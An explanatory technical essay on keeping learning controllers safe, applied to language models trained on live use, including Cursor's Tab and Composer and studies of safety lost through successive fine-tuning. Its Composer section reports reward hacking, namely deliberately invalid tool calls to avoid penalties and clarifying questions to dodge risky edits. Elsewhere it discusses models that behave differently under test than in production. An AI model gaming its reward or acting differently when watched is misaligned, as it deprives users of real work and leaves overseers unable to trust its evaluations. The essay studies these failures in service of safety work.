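The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at the boundary. If the safety margin runs from 1 down to 0, the formula is

λ = (e^(p(1 − margin)) − 1)/(e^p − 1),

where p controls how late the intervention comes. At a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 but only 0.08 for p = 5. Blending also scales the learner's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the system explores less near the boundary. At the boundary itself, the trusted controller takes over completely.

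Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The table shows the average number of safety violations and, in the last two columns, the average score.

| Task | No filter | Barrier filter | Simplex | AutoSafe | Simplex score | AutoSafe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 74.4 | 43.8 | 0 | 0 | 384.5 | 477.7 |
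| Controlling blood glucose | 24.4 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | −124.0 | −131.2 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 2,437 | 877 | 50 | 0 | 17.5 | 740.8 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,896 | 17,502 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 |

AutoSafe's clearest advantage is on the quadrotor. On the glucose task, Simplex scored slightly better, and on the four-legged robot, the scores varied too much between runs to tell which was better. The barrier filter led to about nine times as many violations on the robot as using no filter, so adding a filter doesn't always make a system safer.

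Simplex had 50 violations and AutoSafe had none, although both used the same kind of trusted controller and boundary. A valid certificate should have ruled out violations under either method, so the certificate probably didn't hold exactly for the quadrotor. AutoSafe may have avoided violations by intervening earlier. Its record there is good experimental evidence of safety, but it isn't a proof.

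In another experiment, the learner's target was up to 0.2 metres from the position that the trusted controller aimed for. When the targets were further away, the learner stopped reducing its need for intervention after about 20,000 steps if the intervention was abrupt, but continued to improve with blending. Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe three times on a real cart and pole, and it relied less on the trusted controller as it learned.

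*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that blend actions as difficult to certify. A mixture of two actions can be worse than either one. If the learner steers left around an obstacle and the trusted controller steers right, the average goes straight into it. AutoSafe also learns p to improve its score, and p rose when the trusted controller's goal conflicted more with the task. The learner therefore has some control over when the safeguard intervenes, although the designer caps p and the takeover at the boundary remains.

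### Making only small changes

Another approach is to limit how far each update can move the controller. A model fitted under one controller may be wrong under another, but measurements from the current loop can show how large a change is safe.

Suppose a controller applies feedback with gain C to a linear plant P, and an engineer wants to add δ to the gain. Stability depends on 1 + P(C + δ), which factors into

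(1 + PC)·(1 + δ·P/(1 + PC)).

The current controller is stable, so the first factor does not cause instability. The second factor does not either if the size of δ·P/(1 + PC) is below 1 at every frequency. P/(1 + PC) is the output's response to a small test signal added to the control while the current controller runs, so the engineer can measure it without a model of the plant.

For the plant G₂ = 1/((s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²) from the earlier section, which becomes unstable at a gain of about 71, the test gives:

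| Current gain | Largest response to a test signal of size 1 | Largest certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 58 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 63 | 0.30 | 3.4 |

The test permits smaller steps as the gain approaches the limit, and it would have ruled out a jump from 50 to 100. It also rules out some safe steps, since the gain could rise from 50 to 70 without causing instability. It certifies each new controller only as a fixed controller, so the engineer must still wait between changes, for the reason D₁ and D₂ illustrate.

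The windsurfing approach repeats such changes to improve performance gradually. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, traces the idea to learning to windsurf and later discussing it with Anderson. A beginner makes gentle corrections at first and tighter ones with experience. In *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, Lee, Anderson and colleagues turned this into a procedure that starts with a stable plant and a cautious controller, then gradually increases the bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which the output still follows the command.

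Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, give explicit rules for continuing and stopping:

1. Fit a model to data from the plant under the current controller.
2. Design a controller for a low bandwidth.
3. Check that the design meets its performance limits, and that the real loop behaves like the modelled one.
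4. If both checks pass, raise the target bandwidth by 10% and design again.
5. If either fails, discard the latest controller and refit the model under the previous one. Stop if no earlier controller remains or refitting no longer helps.

In a test on a simulated robot arm, the procedure started with a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second and raised it by 10% at a time. The model needed refitting at 1.0 and again at 8.2. After about 50 increases, the procedure stopped at 11.2 because no design for a higher bandwidth met the performance limits. An earlier version, without the new rules, had reached 12, which is 7% higher. However, its model's largest error in predicting the real loop was 2.15, about eight times the 0.26 under the new rules.

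The comparison in step 3 requires running the new controller on the real plant, so it reveals a bad controller only after deployment. Kosut suggests using old data to rule out some candidates beforehand. If a candidate sets the control to u = C(r − y), then the command r = y + u/C would have made it produce the recorded control u and output y. If the recorded output follows that command too poorly, the engineer can reject the candidate without running it. A candidate that passes this check may still fail it on the next data.

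Kosut also warns that repeated fitting and redesign can settle on a controller that isn't the best, much as retraining can settle on a model that is performatively stable but not optimal.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer must know in advance | What it guarantees | What happens without a safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A and B, or every possible version of them; stable starting gains | Bounded state for any learner with bounded gains | The monitor has no safe gains to keep |
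| Simplex | The recoverable region, and how far the learner can move the state between checks | The state stays in the recoverable region | The handover may not prevent failure |
| Barrier filter | The effect of the control and a valid bound on model error | The state stays in the safe set | At some states the filter has no permitted action |
| AutoSafe | Same as Simplex | Full takeover at the boundary, as safe as the trusted controller | The blend moves towards an unsafe action |
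| Small steps | A stabilising controller and its measured response | Each sufficiently small change gives a stable fixed controller | The engineer has no safe way to collect the first data |

A designer can combine these methods, for example by changing the controller in small steps while using Simplex to keep the system within the safe boundary. But the combination still needs a safe starting point, and a fault can leave the system without one. If an aircraft's certified controller can no longer fly it, Rushby suggests switching off the protection and letting the adaptive controller try, as a "Hail Mary". That may be the best remaining chance, but a person or an automatic system has to recognise when the certified controller has become the greater danger, and Rushby's doubts about both manual and automatic switching apply to that decision too.

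## Applying the analysis to language models updated from live use

The methods in the previous sections need equations for the environment, or at least measurements of how it responds. When a language model learns from its users, its environment is many people and whatever they are working on, which is much harder to describe. Most developers avoid the problem by fixing the weights before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this as a cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying.

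The best-documented exception is Cursor, a code editor whose maker has trained two models on live use.

### Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Many of its suggestions used to be distracting. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained it to show fewer bad ones.

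In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it makes no suggestion below that point. More generally, with a reward of A for acceptance and a penalty of B for rejection, the threshold is B/(A + B). The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

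Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model acts partly at random, and each update makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The calculation is valid only for actions chosen by the current model, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to collect data for the next update. At the time of the post, each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

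The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if users had accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 80, the new model would have made 79 suggestions, with about 20 accepted and 59 rejected. The gain came almost entirely from removing unwanted suggestions, which was the aim.

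The threshold applies to p, which depends on the user as well as the code. Suppose programmers come to trust Tab and accept some suggestions without reading them, adding 10 percentage points to every p. Tab will then show suggestions that a careful reader would accept only 15% of the time, and the reward will count the careless acceptances as successes. The log also doesn't record whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that Tab withheld. Only random variation in the model's behaviour provides that information, much as test signals provide persistent excitation in adaptive control.

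### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they had extended Tab's approach to it:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions.
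2. Software converts the users' responses into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates a change to all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering work.
5. If the tests reveal no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains its models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Learning from real users avoids the error introduced by simulating them.

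They report an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The results are reported without sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are. Faster responses could also account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Whether an edit remains in the code is probably the best of these measures, because it depends on what the programmer does later and not only on a first reaction. None of the measures shows whether the code is secure or whether Composer still refuses harmful requests.

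This account describes Cursor's practice in March 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company that August (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Two failures of the reward

Composer sometimes found ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues describe two.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no penalty for failing them.

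Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, which is what Tab earns for silence. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which is discarded and effectively earns 0, is the better choice. Updates that make honest attempts at such tasks less likely must also make other outputs more likely, and the model could produce broken calls instead. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

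In the second failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but Jackson and colleagues found that the incentive to ask never reversed, and that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

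They attribute this to the reward function and don't report whether users changed as well. An invented model shows how users' reactions could produce the same pattern. Let e be the share of requests that Composer answers with an edit, and suppose it edits the safest ones first. Let x be the extra chance that users reject an edit because earlier questions have made them impatient. If requests range evenly from certain success to certain failure, the riskiest request that Composer still edits succeeds with probability 1 − e − x. With 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a question, editing that request is worth 1 − 2e − 2x more than asking about it. The coupled system is

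e′ = e + η(1 − 2e − 2x)
x′ = x + α(k(1 − e) − x),

where η is the learning rate, α is how quickly users react, and k is how strongly questions annoy them.

A frozen analysis with x = 0 finds that e settles at 0.5, so Composer edits whenever success is more likely than failure. Now let users react, with k = 0.5. Once they have settled, x = 0.5(1 − e), and the value of editing the riskiest request becomes −e. This is negative for every positive e, so however rarely Composer edits, it gains by editing less. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5:

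| Update | Share edited, users frozen | Share edited, users reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 11% |
| 30 | 50% | 5% |

A small penalty for each question changes the outcome. When k = 0.5, a penalty of q makes the share of edits settle at q, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps it at 50%. A penalty of 1 makes Composer edit everything, including requests too ambiguous to edit safely. If k is really 0.25, a penalty of 0.5 makes the share settle at 67% instead. The designer has to know how users react to being asked in order to choose the penalty.

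Cursor caught the problem by monitoring the share of edits separately from the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour, which they call reward hacking, is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation because real users notice when the work isn't done, so each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This argument is reasonable for failures that annoy users, but they may not complain about behaviour that pleases them, such as the flattering and harmful advice in the earlier manipulation experiments.

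### Which assumptions still hold

The earlier guarantees rest on assumptions that Cursor's loop meets only in part.

| Assumption | In Cursor's loop | What the developer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Holds for weights and logs, but not for users' trust, habits and skill | How long users inspect an edit; defects found later |
| Known target | Fails, because the reward only approximates good work | Agreement between the reward and expert reviews of randomly chosen edits |
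| Convex loss | Fails for neural networks | Nothing that would restore it |
| Bounded sensitivity | Unknown | Behaviour of users who stay on an old checkpoint |
| Safe fallback | Mostly holds | Time needed to withdraw a checkpoint; code already accepted |

An autopilot has a reference model of how the aircraft should respond, but Composer has no such standard for the right edit to an unfamiliar program. A proof that Composer's reward converges would therefore have held even while it was making broken tool calls. The theorem that no-regret learners produce stable mixtures doesn't apply to Composer, because its loss isn't convex.

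Sensitivity can be measured in principle, but frequent releases make it easy to underestimate. Hardt's estimate uses three successive models, and three Composer releases span only ten hours, which is probably far too short for programmers' habits to change. Keeping some users on an old checkpoint for a few months, and measuring beginners and experts separately, would give a better estimate.

Timescale separation also looks doubtful. If users take three weeks to settle, Cursor could release about 100 checkpoints in that time. Averaging might still be accurate if those checkpoints together changed Composer's behaviour very little, so the relevant speed is how much its behaviour changes per week, not how often Cursor releases checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues report that feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, but this delay may grow because they expect agents to work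 alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. In the traffic example, a delay of one step roughly halved the highest safe learning rate.

The last assumption is easier to meet here than in an aircraft. A programmer can stop using the assistant and write code by hand, and the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. Neither step removes faulty code that programmers have already accepted or restores skills they have lost through lack of practice.

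### How evaluations expire

A safety evaluation describes the model as tested. The Oxford article argues that if the weights keep changing after release, the evaluation gradually stops describing the model in use. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes tests for malware, exploits and secure coding, then learns from its users for six months.

CodeBot could change in three ways without anyone attacking it. It could learn more about exploits from security researchers with legitimate questions. It could become less willing to refuse, because users who object to a refusal often have a good reason. And it could learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than elsewhere.

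Refusals are particularly at risk of weakening when the reward is user satisfaction. A criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied, so complying earns a good reward from honest and dishonest users alike. As with Composer's questions, the incentive never reverses. The developer has to add a penalty for harmful help separately, because the users who receive it won't report it.

Some evidence already supports the third concern. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, reports that a model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently during training than in production. A good result in a simulated test is weaker evidence about live use if the model can distinguish the two.

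Continuous testing would help, but the article warns that the tests could enter the data the model learns from. The model could then learn to pass them without being safe. The article suggests several other responses, including limits on how far a model may drift before evaluators test it again, and logs of what the model learned from each update. It also proposes checking directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact after each update, though it notes that the tools for this don't yet exist.

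The argument applies to Cursor, except that Composer's weights change in steps, so evaluators could test each checkpoint as a fixed object. An automated suite can run within a five-hour cycle, but a careful investigation by outside experts would usually take longer than the checkpoint stays in use.

In January 2026, the Oxford article described continual learning at scale for frontier models as well in the future. Tab was already learning from live use, and Composer's loop became public two months later. In Cursor's own tests, Composer 2 performed at frontier level on public coding benchmarks (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The problem is therefore closer than the article suggests, at least for coding.

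### Safety lost through successive fine-tuning

Cursor has not published safety scores for successive checkpoints. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that fine-tune a model on one subject after another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (*SafeAnchor*, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples each, and later added finance and science. Their safety score averages the percentages for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias.

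| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

None of the subjects was meant to teach harmful behaviour, but three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning removed more than half the score. The order of the subjects made little difference. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three rounds, but only to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

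All these runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Another of the Oxford proposals is to separate the stable parts of a model that encode safety from the parts that learn. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of continual-learning methods that freeze the original weights and put new knowledge in separate modules. The LoRA results show that freezing the original weights is not enough, because the added parts can change what the whole model does.

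To protect the model, SafeAnchor first uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changing the LoRA parameters would most affect the model's safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. It then removes most or all of each training update's movement along those directions. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0), full removal leaves (0, 4). SafeAnchor also penalises differences between the model's answers to the safety examples and those of the model from the previous round.

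After each subject, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, the model gets extra training that includes safety examples. The projection accounts for most of the improvement, raising the three-subject score from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding the penalty raises it to 83.7, and adding the tests raises it to 85.2. SafeAnchor reduces performance on the three subjects by only 1.3 points.

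The important directions move as the model learns. When Guo and colleagues did not update them after each subject, the final score dropped to 80.1. Anyone who monitors the mechanisms behind refusal, as the Oxford article proposes, would probably have to find them repeatedly.

SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. After five subjects, the model has lost nearly 11% of its original score, although the monitor is set to allow a drop of only 5%. One reason may be that the monitor checks only refusals, while the score also includes truthfulness and bias. If the score kept falling at the average rate of these five rounds, about 2.2% a round, it would halve after about 31 rounds.

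The absolute scores warrant some caution. An average of 91.4 is possible only if the original model scored at least 74% on truthfulness. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports only about 38% to 43% on the same benchmark for newer models after fine-tuning. The two papers may score the benchmark differently, so the decline within each experiment is more informative than a comparison between the papers.

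Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for differing from the original safe model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
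| EWC, which protects parameters important to earlier tasks | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which gives each task separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Leaving out high-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The paper's own method, in the last row, leaves out high-gradient examples. These are the examples that would change the model most, often because they require a very short answer where the model would normally give a long one. Leaving them out reduced harm on all three models and needed no safety data, but it added 51% to the computation. Clipping large gradients instead lowered the rate on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%.

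The ranking of defences isn't settled. O-LoRA did better than EWC in these tests but slightly worse in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so a developer would have to test the defences on its own model and data.

A limit on drift also needs a suitable measure of distance. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, note that a layer's output can change because its weights change or because its inputs do. Restricting one layer's weights therefore doesn't determine its output if earlier layers are still learning, and restricting its internal signals on known harmful prompts doesn't determine its behaviour on other prompts. They constrain both the weights and the signals, and report the lowest harm scores among the methods they compared on four models. They tested single rounds of fine-tuning, so the result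 doesn't show how well the protection holds up over many rounds.

These experiments used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and supervised training on new subjects. A five-hour update from users' reactions may move the weights much less, and its data are closer to what the model already does. The experiments show that harmless-looking updates can add up to a large loss of safety, but they don't measure how quickly a system like Composer would lose it.

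### The case against freezing

Freezing the weights would prevent this kind of loss, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that it carries its own risks. They consider systems that still receive a reward signal after release and work in an environment too complex to learn completely in advance. Goals change, situations arise that training didn't cover, and the environment keeps changing, partly because of the system's own actions. A fixed policy then gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it. They conclude that the best learner for such a system never stops learning.

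Their examples include Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a matching system that learned from completed rides. Each match moved a driver and so changed which matches were possible next. The system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and reduced riders' waiting times. Before the global launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies to measure the difference.

A fixed policy that was safe when tested may become unsafe as the world changes, and relying on people to notice and retrain it is also risky. This answers the objection that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly. For example, if researchers discover a security hole in a popular library, a coding assistant whose weights haven't changed may go on recommending the vulnerable version, which makes its advice more dangerous than before.

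This is a good argument against treating a frozen model as permanently safe. It doesn't show that a model learning from live use is safer, because the gains at Lyft and Cursor are mainly in performance. A developer can also handle many changes without continual training, by giving a fixed model current documentation or releasing a carefully tested update every few months. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining counts as adaptation, but object that it leaves the timing to human judgement. The resulting delay can help safety by giving people time to examine the new version.

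The argument also depends on a reward signal that the developer can trust. Acceptance is reasonable evidence that a programmer wanted a suggestion, but poor evidence that the code has no hidden flaw. User satisfaction is an even worse guide to which requests a model should refuse. A developer could therefore let some behaviour adapt to live rewards while testing refusals and security against standards that don't depend on users' reactions.

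Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also advise developers to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions. This makes safety harder to manage, because developers need clearly identified versions to restore an earlier model and to measure how much the current one differs from it.

### Small losses that pass every test

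Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint every five hours, which makes 144 in a 30-day month. Each must keep at least 99.5% of its predecessor's safety score. If every update loses the full 0.5%, all of them pass, and the share of the original score left at the end of the month is

0.995¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.49.

A model that began with a score of 90 would end with about 44. The developer would have 144 successful test reports, and no single update would explain the drop.

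These numbers are invented, and real updates would sometimes raise the score. But updates that respond to the same incentive, such as satisfying users who dislike refusals, would tend to push the score in the same direction. The decline might also be uneven. Bach and colleagues cite evidence that safe models occupy a "safety basin" in parameter space, and that safety collapses abruptly at its edge. A large loss could therefore follow a series of tiny ones.

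A second test could reject any checkpoint that scores below 95% of the original model's score. In the example, ten updates pass and the eleventh fails, 55 hours after the start. The first test limits the size of each step, while the second defines a set of acceptable models and keeps the system inside it. This set is forward invariant with respect to the measured score, provided the developer enforces the test on every update. The test does not constrain anything the score leaves out, including changes in the users.

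The fixed comparison is also easier to make reliably. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prompts, and the developer tests each model on a separate random sample. Detecting a 5% drop in the refusal rate (4.5 percentage points) at two standard errors takes about 360 prompts per model, while detecting a 0.5% drop (0.45 points) takes about 36,000. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce these numbers, but repeated testing on one set could favour updates that happen to do well on those prompts. The developer should keep some test prompts out of both training and routine checks.

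SafeAnchor makes both kinds of comparison. Its penalty compares each model with its predecessor, and its monitor compares each model with the original. Jackson and colleagues say the tests in Composer's loop guard against an update that is worse than the previous version, but they do not specify a fixed baseline. The comparison with the predecessor is still worth keeping because it catches sudden faults and helps identify the update that caused them.

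A fixed reference will sometimes need to change, for example when a developer decides the original model refused too many legitimate security questions. Someone should then explicitly approve a new reference and record why. If the reference changed automatically with each release, the second test would be the same as the first.
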